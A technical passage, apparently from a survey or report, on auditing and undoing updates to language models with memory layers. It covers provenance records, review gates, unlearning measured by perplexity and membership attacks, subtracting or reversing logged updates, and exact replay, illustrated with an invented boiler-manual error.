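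The records make removal much more precise. In a set of 10,000 pages, one contributor had worked on 99. Without record-level links, honoring that person's removal request would mean deleting all 10,000. Deleting only the 99 would still remove other people's work, because each had several authors.

Xue also tested whether better records help a model forget. He finetuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers that another model had generated from 10,000 of the pages. He then applied an unlearning method called NPO, which trains the model to give lower probability to a chosen set of texts, the forget set. He compared two forget sets, one made of the records that OriginBlame linked to a contributor and the other of the same number of random records. Successful unlearning would raise the model's perplexity on the forget set and keep it low on the other text. Before unlearning,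 perplexity was 4.5 on the forget set and 5.0 on the text to keep.

| Contributor's share of the training text | Linked records: forget set | Linked records: text to keep | Random records: forget set | Random records: text to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.9% | 8.3 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| 11.3% | 7.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| 5.4% | 7.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 7.4 |

The linked records caused less collateral damage than the random sets for all three contributors. But for two of them the model also forgot less, which may explain part of the advantage. The results come from single runs, each condition used its own text to retain, and a second measure of damage, based on word overlap, showed no consistent difference. With RMU, another unlearning method, the model hardly forgot anything, and the random sets did slightly less damage.

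Forgetting was also incomplete. After NPO, the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers in the linked sets from partial prompts, compared with 76% before. Xue concludes that identifying the source is necessary but not sufficient. A memory table offers more direct ways to undo an update than NPO, but they also depend on finding the right batches.

OriginBlame has two limits that matter for a write log. It records only the direct link from the raw source to the final text. In Xue's own test, it could trace a generated answer to a Wikipedia page, but it had no field for the model that generated the answer. It also can't add links to a dataset after the fact, so a team has to start recording before the first batch.

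### Review before release

Sparse updates are easy to hold back for review because a program can write the changed rows to a small separate table and leave the main table unchanged. When the model looks up a slot, it takes the value from the small table if the slot is there and from the main table otherwise. The reviewer can then run the same questions with and without the update. The small table is no larger than the old values that the log stores for the same batch. Nobody has published such a setup for memory layers, but it needs no new technique.

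What should the reviewer run? Pu, Zhao and Yin (2026), in *PAPER2LLM++*, describe a system that decides automatically whether to accept an update. It reads research papers about the failures of language models, checks whether the current model has the same failure, and creates up to four sets of training examples to correct it. It then trains a temporary update on each set and scores it:

$$U = G - \lambda P - \mu Q$$

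$G$ is the improvement on the new task, $P$ the loss on tasks learned from earlier papers, and $Q$ the loss of general ability. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ stay the same for every paper. Each quantity also has its own limit, so a large gain can't make up for a large loss. If no candidate passes, the model stays unchanged.

After each accepted update, the system sets aside up to 50 test examples from the paper's benchmark. It reruns these frozen probes at every later update to detect forgetting, and never trains on them. In a stream of 30 papers, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters kept 85.0% and 83.7% of their gains, compared with 80.2% and 78.1% for the best competing method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some competing methods used far less computation.

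When the system accepted the candidate with the largest gain, the models gained 8.7 points on average, but only 53.8% of the gains survived later updates. When it also counted losses, the average gain was 7.3 points and 80.9% of the gains survived.

The gate still let harmful updates through. When Pu and colleagues applied each of the 30 papers separately, six lowered the model's scores on held-out questions. A rejected update leaves the model unchanged, so these losses must have come from updates that passed. One possible reason is that the system tests a temporary update trained for 60 steps, then discards it and trains a new one for 1,500 steps. Pu and colleagues describe no second check before the system adopts the longer update. Their system uses LoRA. With memory slots, a team could easily avoid this mismatch by releasing exactly the rows that the reviewer tested.

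Fifty probes are also too few to detect small losses. If the model answers half of them correctly, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Comparing the same questions before and after an update reduces this error, but a drop of one or two points would still be hard to detect.

### What happens to earlier approvals

A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and other approvals that refer to one exact file. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that losing these approvals is a greater burden on a team than computing an update, because the team has to repeat the tests on the new file.

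Their own solution applies to models that store each weight as a 4-bit code. Each code stands for a small range of values, and they train the model to store new knowledge only as offsets within those ranges. Rounding the updated weights therefore recovers the released file exactly. They do not claim that the old approvals cover the updated model, since it behaves differently. In one sequence of six updates, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by 8.2 points after the first update, even though the released file could still be recovered exactly.

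Liu and colleagues also found that the number of changes poorly predicts how much performance drops. Their method occasionally has to issue a new file, which lowers scores by an average of 0.8 points across four benchmarks. A new file in which 1.2% of the codes had changed lowered scores about as much as one in which 34.6% had. The average comes from only five such events, but the finding suggests that changing only 0.05% of the table is not enough reason to approve a memory update.

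An approval for a memory-layer model should therefore name the starting checkpoint and the last log step that the reviewer examined. Some test results would still hold at later steps, because in Lin and colleagues' model a text that reads none of the changed slots gives exactly the same output as before. By the earlier estimate, which assumes randomly spread reads and writes, about 28% of 20-token tests would be unaffected after a trivia batch and practically none after a document batch. The reviewer could run the remaining tests in order, starting with those whose lookup results the update changes most.

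### Review after an incident

In an invented example, a company that services boilers runs a model like Lin and colleagues' and updates it from a shared folder. Each step trains on one paragraph and updates 10,000 slots. On 12 May, an employee uploads a draft manual that gives a boiler's maximum pressure as 8 bar instead of the correct 6. The draft's 14 paragraphs become steps 4,101 to 4,114. On 15 May, someone uses the draft to write a list of frequently asked questions, which becomes steps 4,390 to 4,392. On 20 May, after step 5,000, a technician reports that the model gave the limit as 8 bar.

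The reviewer starts with the model's answer, "8 bar", which has a probability of 0.90. Removing the changes from step 4,107, when the model was trained on the paragraph about pressure, lowers the probability only to 0.85, because the model also learned the figure from the list of questions. According to the provenance record, the draft was a source for that list. Removing the changes from all 17 steps together lowers the probability to 0.05.

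Next, the reviewer reads the texts used in step 4,107. Both the rewrites and the original paragraph contain the figure 8 bar, so the error came from the draft, not the rewriting model. The reviewer also looks up what else the same employee uploaded that week.

The log shows that the 17 steps made 170,000 slot changes. Later batches changed the same slots again, on average six to nine times if the writes fell at random, which limits the ways to undo the update. The dates narrow the search for affected answers, because an answer from before 12 May can't have come from the draft through the memory table. If the company keeps its users' questions, the reviewer can rerun those from the eight days after the upload, with and without the 17 steps, and list the answers that change.

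Review before release would probably have missed the error. The model learned what the document said, so it would have scored well on the new material, and a wrong pressure limit would not have lowered its scores on older probes. A list of changed answers would work better. If the company had asked the model its most important questions before and after each update, a reviewer could have noticed that "6 bar" had become "8 bar".

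### Lessons from agent memory

Developers of AI agents already face a version of this problem. Many agents keep notes, summaries, saved tool results and reusable procedures between tasks. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works on such systems. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing how an agent used it, and only 27 with any form of rollback. They argue that audit and rollback fail together because both depend on provenance. If a system didn't record where a stored item came from and which actions relied on it, nobody can explain those actions or work out which ones to reverse. They base this argument on their reading of the literature and did not test it by adding provenance to a system.

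The 27 works also cover very different operations: some restore a stored fact, some clean up after a half-finished task, and some reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues expect the last kind to be the rarest. In the boiler case, correcting the slots would not reset a boiler that a technician had already set to 8 bar.

Changing a record can also leave information derived from it out of date. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six existing agent memory systems after someone deletes or corrects a record or changes a tool that it depends on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items, including summaries and procedures made from the old record, stayed in use. Their own method first withdraws everything derived from the record, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and returns each item to use only after it passes checks. With complete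 provenance, none of the outdated items remained in use, which follows directly from withdrawing them all.

Rebuilding was less successful, restoring 22.4% of the repairable items after deletions on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Checking only the format of items let through 88.6% of the outdated ones, and checking only their performance on tasks let through 29.8%. Using both checks caught them all, but Zhao and colleagues warn that an item that passes may still be wrong in situations they did not test.

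When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links in the provenance record at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. With 5% missing, 61.8% did. A missing link hides an item and can also hide everything made from it. If every batch in a write log came straight from an original document, losing the source of 1% of the batches would hide only about 1% of them. More would be hidden if some batches came from derived documents. Without the link from the list of questions to the draft, the boiler company's reviewer would have removed 14 steps, and the model would probably still have answered "8 bar".

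Zhao and colleagues also tried repairing a model's weights and its stored items separately. Repairing only the weights left 83.4% of later actions dependent on outdated information, because the agent could still use the old items. Repairing only the stored items hardly changed what the weights reproduced. The boiler company would likewise need to correct both the slots and the list of questions in the shared folder, because a later update from the uncorrected list could teach the model the wrong figure again.

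### What a reviewer can't read

No one can read "8 bar" from a slot's 1,024 numbers, or from the change one batch makes to them, so reviewers depend on the stored texts. If the company deletes those texts, for example to protect its users' privacy, reviewers can still see from the log which slots changed, but not what information the batch contained.

There can be too much text for a reviewer to read in full. Lin and colleagues' document run used about 117,000 synthetic texts for only 100 questions, with up to 60 million tokens in total. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 3,000 hours to read them. The 1,824 original paragraphs would take about 12 hours at 100 words each, so a reviewer could realistically read all the originals but only a sample of the synthetic rewrites.

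Random sampling detects common faults but often misses isolated ones. If a rewriting model garbles 1% of its texts, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a single paragraph produced 64 bad texts, the same sample would miss them all 85% of the time. Automatic checks could help, for instance by flagging rewrites with numbers that don't appear in the original. They would not have caught the error in the boiler manual, because its rewrites matched the draft, so the review needed someone who knew that the limit was 6 bar.

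## Undoing an update by restoring or subtracting

In the boiler example, the reviewer traced the wrong pressure limit to 17 update steps. The company now wants to undo those steps and keep what the model learned from other batches. With a full log, it can copy the old values back into the changed slots or subtract the logged changes from the current values. Neither method requires further training. Whether they work depends on how later batches changed the same slots and on what the company means by undoing.

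### The never-written state

The strictest target for a rollback is the never-written state, which the model would be in if it had never trained on the chosen batch and everything else had happened as recorded. In the six-slot table without batch A, the slots would hold 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.35 and 0.5. Slot 5 would hold 0.35 because batch B would have moved it halfway from 0 to 0.7.

Undoing an update is a different goal from making the model stop giving an answer. A model can learn to withhold "8 bar" while its slots still hold the information, and a reworded question might bring it out. Conversely, even a perfect rollback of the draft manual's 14 steps would leave in place what the model learned from the list of questions, so the model would probably still answer "8 bar".

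Tests of forgetting also need a comparison with a model that never trained on the deleted text. In membership inference, a common test, an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether the model trained on a certain text. Researchers often take a score no better than guessing as a sign that the model has forgotten the text. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this assumption on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters by retraining without the deleted records. The retrained models scored close to guessing on one benchmark but not on the other, where requiring a score near guessing would have rejected a correct deletion.

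A model's outputs can also fail to show what information remains inside it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about deleted texts is left in a model's internal vectors. A retrained model had 0.002 bits, while the best of five unlearning methods left 0.08 bits in a Llama model. The usual output-based score did not show this difference.

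### Two operations on slot 5

Batch A changed slots 2 and 5. Restoring puts back the values from before A, and subtracting removes A's logged changes of 0.4 and 0.3:

| Slot | Now | After restoring | After subtracting | Never-written state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Both methods are exact for slot 2, because no later batch wrote to it. For slot 5, restoring also destroys B's later write. Subtracting keeps the 0.2 that B added, but B computed that number while A's 0.3 was in the slot, so the result is 0.15 too low. Doing nothing would have left the slot 0.15 too high.

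If A affected later writes only through the slot's own value, and a fraction $f$ of A's change survives those writes, doing nothing leaves an error of $f$ times the change, and subtracting the change leaves an error of $1 - f$ times it. Subtracting therefore brings the slot closer to the value it would have had without A only if more than half of the change survives. After a second halfway step like B's, only a quarter would survive, and subtracting would leave three times the error of doing nothing. In a real table, each later write probably removes much less than half of an earlier change, but nobody has measured how much.

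In the boiler model, restoring works only for recent batches. The model changed 1% of its slots at each step, and 893 steps followed step 4,107. If writes fell on slots at random, later batches would have rewritten all but about one of the 10,000 slots changed at step 4,107. Restoring all 10,000 would erase about 89,000 later slot changes. In Lin and colleagues' trivia run, each batch wrote to only one slot in 2,000, so on the same assumption about 61% of the slots written by the first batch would not have been rewritten by the end.

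The reviewer's earlier test, which cut the probability of "8 bar" from 0.90 to 0.05, was a temporary subtraction. Making it permanent would suppress the wrong answer, but the table would still contain changes from later batches that were computed while the draft's content was present.

Even a complete list of old and new values isn't enough to work out the never-written state. Suppose B had added 0.2 to whatever slot 5 held, instead of moving it halfway to 0.7. The log would show the same change, from 0.3 to 0.5, but without A the slot would end at 0.2, and subtraction would be exact. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs B's texts and loss function.

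Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a related result for methods that receive only the finished model and the data to forget. Two training sets can produce the same model, but retraining on each set without the same deleted data can produce two very different models. In that case, no such method can come close to both retrained models and keep the model useful.

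### Subtracting updates from dense networks

Subtracting logged batch updates goes back to Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. They wanted companies to be able to honor deletion requests under European data protection law without retraining their models. During training, the model's owner notes which examples are in which batch and saves the change that each batch makes to the weights. To delete someone's data, the owner subtracts the changes from every batch that contained it:

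$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b \in S} \Delta\theta_b$$

Here $\theta$ are the trained weights, $S$ is the set of affected batches, and $\Delta\theta_b$ is the change from batch $b$.

Graves and colleagues tested the method on ResNet18, an image classifier, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR100, which has 600 images in each of 100 classes. On CIFAR100, subtracting the updates from about 6% of the batches immediately removed the model's ability to recognize the target images. Accuracy on the other images also fell, but a little further training restored it.

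A membership attack on a set of individual CIFAR100 images correctly identified 97.5% of them as training data before subtraction and none afterwards, even without further training. When the model was instead trained further without those images, the attack still identified 9% after one pass through the data and reached zero only after three.

Accuracy stayed close to its earlier level when 1% or less of the batches were undone, but it dropped quickly beyond that. The share of batches to undo rises faster than the amount of deleted data, because an image normally appears once in every pass. Deleting one image after ten passes means undoing ten batches, including what the model learned from every other image in them. A memory log that stored each text's part of a change, as described for mixed batches, would avoid this extra loss under plain gradient descent.

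Graves and colleagues note that subtracting an update doesn't produce the same model as retraining. If training used batches 0, 1 and 2 and the owner subtracts batch 1, the model keeps the batch 2 update, which was computed after batch 1 had already changed the model. They did not compare their models with one that had never seen the deleted images, so the size of this error is unknown. The perfect score against the attack may even result from this error. Such attacks usually mistake some unseen images for training data, so a rate of exactly zero could mean that subtraction pushed the model past the state it would have had if it had never seen the images.

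Storage is the main burden. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so each saved update takes about 45 MB at 4 bytes per weight. Graves and colleagues suggest saving only the updates from batches with data that someone may later ask to remove. They also argue that storage usually costs less than retraining.

In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2024) found that the damage also grows with batch size. Their version saves only part of each layer's update and later subtracts that part. In their tests on small image classifiers, this preserved accuracy without further training and took much less storage. Overshooting would fit this result, though they do not offer that explanation. If later training has already undone some of a batch's change, subtracting all of it removes too much.

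The boiler company would subtract 17 of 5,000 batches, or 0.34%, which is below the level at which Graves and colleagues saw much damage. This is only weak reassurance, because average accuracy can stay the same while answers that depend on a few hundred slots get worse. The company would need to test the model on questions that use the affected slots.

### Reversing the optimizer's arithmetic

If the optimizer uses momentum, a rollback has to restore the optimizer's running averages as well as the slots. In the AdamW forum example, if someone had reset the first group of numbers to 1 after step one, step two would still have lowered them to about 0.932, mostly because of leftover momentum.

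Zhong, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWIFT*, recover both by algebra instead of storing copies. Their system handles crashes in large training runs. If one machine fails during an update, the surviving machines may have updated some layers and not others. They return the finished layers to their earlier state and continue from there. Without weight decay, one step of gradient descent with momentum is

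$$m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, m_t$$

where $x$ is a weight, $g$ the gradient, $m$ the momentum, $\mu$ the share of momentum that carries over and $\eta$ the learning rate. The reverse step is

$$x_t = x_{t+1} + \eta\, m_t, \qquad m_{t-1} = \frac{m_t - g_t}{\mu}$$

Reversing the update requires no extra information except the gradient, which training software normally keeps in memory until the next step. The same approach works for Adam and AdamW. LAMB, an optimizer for very large batches, scales each layer's update by the overall size of its weights, so the program must save that size too. AMSGrad can't be reversed because it keeps only the larger of two numbers at each step, and the program can't recalculate the one it discarded.

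Zhong and colleagues found that rounding errors from reversing a step did not affect the accuracy of the final model. In a test on an image classifier with 1.23 billion parameters, their system cut recovery time by 98.9% compared with reloading a checkpoint.

They reverse only the latest step. To undo batch A in the six-slot table, someone would have to reverse C, then B, then A, and would lose all three. They would also need the gradient of every step they reversed. Rounding errors become a problem over many steps because each reversal divides the momentum, including any error in it, by $\mu$. With $\mu$ = 0.9, an error grows about 38,000-fold over 100 steps. Storing old values is safer for a memory table, but a logger that uses AdamW could reverse the last step to recover the running averages without saving them.

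### Carrying a change through later writes

Hara's correction for later steps would get slot 5 right, because it subtracts only the part of A's change that survives B's write. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, works out when this correction is exact. He studies a model's memory of a conversation, which changes as the model reads while its trained weights stay fixed, but the mathematics applies to any memory with updates of the form

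$$M_t = M_{t-1}A_t + b_t$$

where $M$ is the memory's content, $A_t$ determines how much of the old content survives step $t$, and $b_t$ is the new content. For B's write to slot 5, $A_t$ is 0.5 and $b_t$ is 0.35.

Ramesh compares two runs, one with the record that someone wants to delete and one without it. He marks them + and −. The difference between their memories right after the record is the receipt, $\Delta_\tau$. By the end of the run, the difference has become

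$$\Delta_T = \Delta_\tau\, A^+_{\tau+1}\cdots A^+_T + \sum_{s=\tau+1}^{T} F_s\, A^+_{s+1}\cdots A^+_T$$

$$F_s = M^-_{s-1}(A^+_s - A^-_s) + (b^+_s - b^-_s)$$

The part before the sum is the receipt carried through all later updates. $F_s$, which Ramesh calls forcing, is the extra difference that arises at step $s$ because the record changed how the model made that update. It follows directly, as his theorem states, that subtracting the carried receipt gives the never-written state if and only if the forcing terms, once carried to the end, sum to zero.

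B's rule for slot 5 is the same with or without A, so there is no forcing and the correction is exact. Now suppose B also reads slot 2. Because A has already put part of the answer in slot 2, B adds only 0.3 to slot 6 instead of the 0.5 it would add without A. Carrying A's changes forward and subtracting them corrects slots 2 and 5 but leaves slot 6 too low by 0.2.

Forcing terms can cancel, so their presence alone does not prove that the correction fails. The theorem explains errors, but calculating the forcing terms requires both runs, and the run without the record already gives the never-written state.

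### Three write rules

What happens to a receipt depends on how the memory combines old and new content. Ramesh distinguishes three rules.

With an additive rule, each write adds to the slot's existing contents, so $A_t$ is 1 and the receipt never changes. Subtracting the original difference is then enough to undo the write. Fountzoulas's notebook works this way, which is why a fact could be removed from it cleanly.

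Under a decaying update rule, each write shrinks the old content before adding its own. To undo an earlier write, the system must shrink that write's receipt by the same factors before subtracting it, and a log of those factors is enough to do this. If one later write keeps 90% of a number and the next keeps 80%, 72% of the receipt for that number remains to be subtracted.

A delta rule looks up what the memory already returns for a key and writes only the difference from the new value. This mixes different parts of the memory. In Ramesh's example, a receipt of (1, 0) becomes (3/8, −1/8) after one such update. Scaling each number separately could not produce the −1/8, because the second number was 0 before the update. The amount subtracted to undo a write therefore has to be carried through every later update in full.

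In the slot memory that Jeong attached to GPT-2, each write blends new content with 95% of the old slot, which resembles a decaying rule. But the slots' content also helps determine which eight slots the next turn changes and what goes into them.

Suppose a slot holds 1 and a user's remark raises it to 1.1. Because of this change, the next turn selects the slot and blends in a value of 2, which gives 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.145. The remark's 0.1 has now shrunk to 0.095, and subtracting that leaves 1.05. But without the remark, the next turn would have selected a different slot, and this one would still hold 1. The other slot is also wrong, because it never received that write. A log of slots and shrinking factors can't show that the remark changed which slot was selected. Jeong did not test deletion.

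Gradient writes to a memory layer resemble the delta rule. If the loss were the squared distance between the lookup's output and a fixed target, a step on one token would change each selected slot in proportion to its read weight and the remaining error, which is a delta update with the read weights as the key. In Lin and colleagues' model, the read weights and the selected slots don't depend on what the slots hold, so undoing A couldn't change where later batches write. Forcing would arise only because the layers above the table respond nonlinearly to its output. The carried correction may therefore work better for trained slots than for conversation memory, but nobody has tried it. For real batches, the correction also requires a Hessian calculation at every later step, which is usually more work than running the step again.

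### Missing answers and remaining traces

Ramesh's main experiment concerns conversation state, not trained slots, but it shows how much a model's state can still differ from the never-written state when the answer is missing. He used Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model. Twenty of its layers fold the conversation into running matrices with a delta rule, and another seven keep separate entries for each token. Each of 40 synthetic contexts contained one record to delete, such as a code in a shipping document, and three records to keep. Another 128 or 1,024 tokens of text followed.

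He tried several ways of deleting the record: telling the model to forget it, hiding its tokens from the attention layers (masking), combining masking with subtraction of the carried receipt, and rebuilding the memory from a checkpoint without the record. He then asked the model directly for the deleted value. In a separate attack, he used the correct value as the guess and averaged the log probability that the model gave it across three fixed queries. The attack's AUC is the chance that it scores a context with the deleted record above one that never contained it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

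| Method | Exact answers out of 40 | AUC of the three-query attack |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 40 | 1.000 |
| Instruction to forget | 33 | 1.000 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.740 |
| Masking and carried receipt | 0 | 0.519 |
| Rebuilding from a checkpoint | 0 | 0.500 |

After the instruction to forget, the model could still return 33 of the 40 values. Masking removed all 40, but the attack could often detect that the record had been there. Adding the carried receipt removed most of the remaining signal. The model answered all 120 questions about the other records correctly under every method, so a test of retained knowledge would not have revealed these differences.

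The attack requires access to the model's probabilities and a correct guess at the deleted value. Ramesh aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured 7.5%, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms in 40 contexts.

In a separate test, he measured how far the running matrices were from the never-written state as the conversation went on. Right after the record, the difference was 30.8% of the size of the never-written matrices. After 4,096 more tokens, it had fallen to 4.5% without any subtraction. Subtracting the original receipt raised it to 27.5%, because later updates had already removed most of what he was subtracting. Subtracting the fully carried receipt lowered it only to 4.4%. By then, nearly all of the remaining difference came from forcing.

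With the later updates held fixed, the carried receipt matched the record's effect almost perfectly, so the calculation was correct. But carrying the receipt took 9.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.3 for processing the text again, and the log of updates it required outgrew a full checkpoint of the running memory after 88 tokens.

### Records with their own rows

A memory with a separate row for each item should be easier to edit than a running matrix. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, built one into the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model. The system records which rows belong to each exchange between the user and the assistant. When the user asks it to forget an exchange, it leaves out those rows and recalculates how much weight each remaining row gets. The model's trained weights don't change.

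Two references served as checks on the edited memory. The first recalculated the weights independently from the same remaining rows, and the edited memory matched it almost exactly. The second processed the whole conversation again without the deleted exchange. The edited memory can differ from this second reference because the model encoded its later rows after reading the exchange.

In one test conversation, the user first gives a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updates it to $400,000. After the system deleted the update, the model answered $350,000, as it did when Ramesh rebuilt the memory. Across 96 conversations, the edited model disclosed the deleted answer in 15, the rebuilt model in 13, and a model that was only told to forget it in 54. The rebuilt model's 13 disclosures show that a model can give an answer without having stored the record, either because the rest of the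 conversation supports it or because the model guesses correctly.

The two memories could still differ despite the small gap between 15 and 13. In a smaller test, the edited model gave the deleted answer a log probability 1.75 lower than the rebuilt model did, so the edit had overshot, as subtraction did with slot 5. An attacker who can compare the edited model with a reference model could look for an answer that is suspiciously unlikely.

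The attack's measured success also depended on how Ramesh summarized the results. When he pooled a membership attack's scores for 16 records, the AUC was 0.517, close to guessing. When he calculated the AUC separately for each record, all 16 values were above 0.5, with a median of 0.67. An audit of a memory table should therefore report results for each deleted batch as well as an average.

The edit took about 25 seconds, as long as rebuilding the same modified memory, so it saved no time. The original Gemma model could process the shortened conversation in 0.7 seconds. Ramesh's program recalculated every set of weights, including those that the deletion did not affect, so a program that skipped the unaffected sets could be faster. A memory table has an advantage because subtracting a batch's changes from its slots requires no recalculation.

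In an ordinary database, entries don't depend on one another, so deleting one gives exactly the database that would exist without it. A language model that uses the database can still give the deleted answer, however. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) studied a 382-million-parameter model trained to look up facts in a database instead of memorizing them. They ran 12,228 deletion tests on 13 databases, each time removing a fact and all its listed aliases. With lookup switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases. With lookup on, it did so in 0.7% of cases on the model's released database and in up to 13.6% on databases they built to make deletion harder.

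When the model still answered correctly after an entry was deleted, the answer nearly always came from a similar entry. For example, after the entry for the capital of the United States was deleted, the lookup found one that gave Washington, D.C. as the government's seat, and the model answered correctly. This happened most often in databases with many similar entries. The lookup may have made it more common, because it returned the closest entry even when none passed the similarity threshold. The databases were also small, with 100 to 240 facts each.

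A database that never held the deleted entry would also have produced these surviving answers, so they are not failed rollbacks. A memory layer would probably behave similarly, because it always returns the $k$ best-matching slots, however poor the match, and those may hold the same fact from other batches.

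## Undoing an update by replaying the later ones

Without batch A, slot 5 would hold 0.35. Restoring its old value gives 0, and subtracting A's change gives 0.2. Replay produces the right number because it runs the later updates again. To replay them, someone returns the six-slot table to its state before A, when every slot held 0, and reruns B without A. This time B moves slot 5 halfway from 0 to 0.7, leaving it at 0.35, and adds 0.5 to slot 6. Batch C doesn't need to run again because it read only slot 1, which neither A nor B changed, so it would add the same 0.1 as before. The slots end at 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.35 and 0.5, which is the never-written state.

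Replay also works in the harder case where B reads slot 2 and therefore adds only 0.3 to slot 6. In the rerun, slot 2 holds 0, so B adds 0.5. The log does not contain this number, because B added 0.3 in the original run.

The state before A can come from a checkpoint or from stored old values. The rerun also needs B's texts and a program that processes them exactly as it did the first time, which is harder to guarantee.

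### A log built for replay

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, tested whether replay can reproduce a dense language model bit for bit after someone deletes part of its training texts. X's program writes down the whole run as a plan before training starts. The GPU processes a few texts at a time, called a microbatch, and adds up the gradients of several microbatches before each update. For each microbatch, the program saves a record of 32 bytes:

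| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Tag computed from the identifiers of the texts, in order | 8 |
| Seed for the random number generators | 8 |
| Learning rate | 4 |
| Number of the update step | 4 |
| Length of the microbatch | 2 |
| Flag that marks the end of an update | 2 |
| Checksum | 4 |

A separate list contains the identifier of every text in the order of use, and a reader can use the tag to check each record against the list. The records contain no weights, gradients or texts, so a replay also needs a checkpoint from before the first deleted text, the remaining texts, and the same model files, software versions, type of GPU and number format. The program resets all random number generators before every microbatch, so deleting a text can't shift the random choices that follow. PyTorch's developers do not promise identical results across versions or devices, and X claims exactness only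 for the recorded setup.

To delete texts, the program first copies the training data without them. Wherever the plan includes a deleted text, the program inserts a dummy text with zero weight in the loss, which keeps the microbatch the same shape and adds nothing to the gradient. The loss is a sum over texts because, with an average, deleting one of four texts would raise the weight of each of the other three from 1/4 to 1/3. The program skips any update that contains only deleted texts, since AdamW can change the model's weights even when the gradient is zero.

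### Three models, reproduced exactly

X continued training two Pythia models, which are open research models, on Wikipedia text. It also trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Replaying each run with nothing deleted reproduced the original model. After each deletion, X compared the replay with a reference run that started from the same checkpoint and used the same dummies.

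| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers compared | 162 million | 2.78 billion | 1.50 billion |
| Deleted texts | Four sets of 20 to 1,013, out of 20,256 | 1,013 out of 20,256 | 400 out of 4,000 |
| Numbers that differed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Records and identifier list | 1.30 MB | 4.10 MB | 0.96 MB |
| Share of one checkpoint | 0.200% | 0.037% | 0.019% |
| Original training time | 370 s | 3,183 s | 1,723 s |
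| Replay time | 311 s | 3,136 s | 1,715 s |

The optimizer's running averages matched too, so the replayed models would continue training the same way as the reference models. But the reference run used mostly the same code as the replay, so a bug in that code would affect both and go unnoticed.

The log is tiny, but its size doesn't include the checkpoints, which take up far more space. Each checkpoint of the 2.8-billion-parameter model takes 11.1 GB, and starting a replay partway through a run requires keeping several. Replay also saved almost no time, taking 98.5% as long as the original training for the largest model.

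X used a single GPU for all runs and tested one deletion request per run. A second request could reuse the same records, because they contain no weights. But the checkpoints that the original run saved after the first deleted text still reflect that text, so the first replay would have to save new ones for the second request.

An exact replay also doesn't show that a model has forgotten anything. On questions about the deleted authors, the Llama model's answers overlapped with the correct ones about as much after the replay (a score of 0.348) as before it (0.345). X trained this model at a very low learning rate and didn't test it before training, so the model may hardly have learned the facts.

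### Which model counts as never having seen the text?

Many models fit the description "trained without the deleted texts". Suppose a run uses six texts in pairs, (a, b), (c, d) and (e, f), and someone deletes b. X's method keeps the original pairing, so the first update uses only a. A team that retrains from scratch would probably repack the texts as (a, c), (d, e) and (f). Text c then contributes to the first update instead of the second, at the first update's learning rate, and every later gradient starts from different weights.

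X measured the difference on the smallest model by comparing three ways of deleting the same texts. Using dummies matched the reference exactly in all four tests. The other two methods, repacking and removing the deleted rows from each microbatch without refilling it, matched in none. Deleting 20 early texts and repacking left the weights about as far from the reference (a distance of 3.24) as deleting 1,013 random texts did (3.19). The distance may therefore depend more on how long ago the two runs diverged than on how much text was deleted. X uses these distances only to prove that the models differ, not to show which is better.

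A company that promises to delete a text therefore has to say which model it is aiming for. Repacking is reasonable if the aim is a model that someone could have trained independently. Keeping the recorded order allows a bit-by-bit check of the result and matches the definition of the never-written state, in which everything else happened as recorded.

Deleting a text can also change which other texts belong in the training set. Many pipelines drop texts that closely resemble earlier ones, so deleting an earlier text can let in a similar one that it had blocked. Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026) study such a filter in *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*. They show that a limit on the number of future deletions determines exactly which excluded texts could still enter, so a service knows what it has to keep. They apply this to ridge regression, a simple linear method, not to language models.

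In the boiler example, suppose the company's filter had rejected the final manual, which gives the correct limit of 6 bar, because it was so similar to the draft. A replay that follows the record would leave out the draft but not add the final manual. The model would stop giving 8 bar, but it would not have learned the correct limit from either document. The company would have to add the final manual as a new update and leave out the three steps from the list of questions, which exists only because of the draft.

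### How much of the run to repeat

A replay has to start before the first deleted text, so that text's position determines how long the replay takes. Suppose a run uses $T$ texts once each and someone deletes $m$ of them at random. The $m$ positions divide the run into $m+1$ stretches, which have the same average length, so the first deleted text comes on average $1/(m+1)$ of the way through. If $K$ is its position, then

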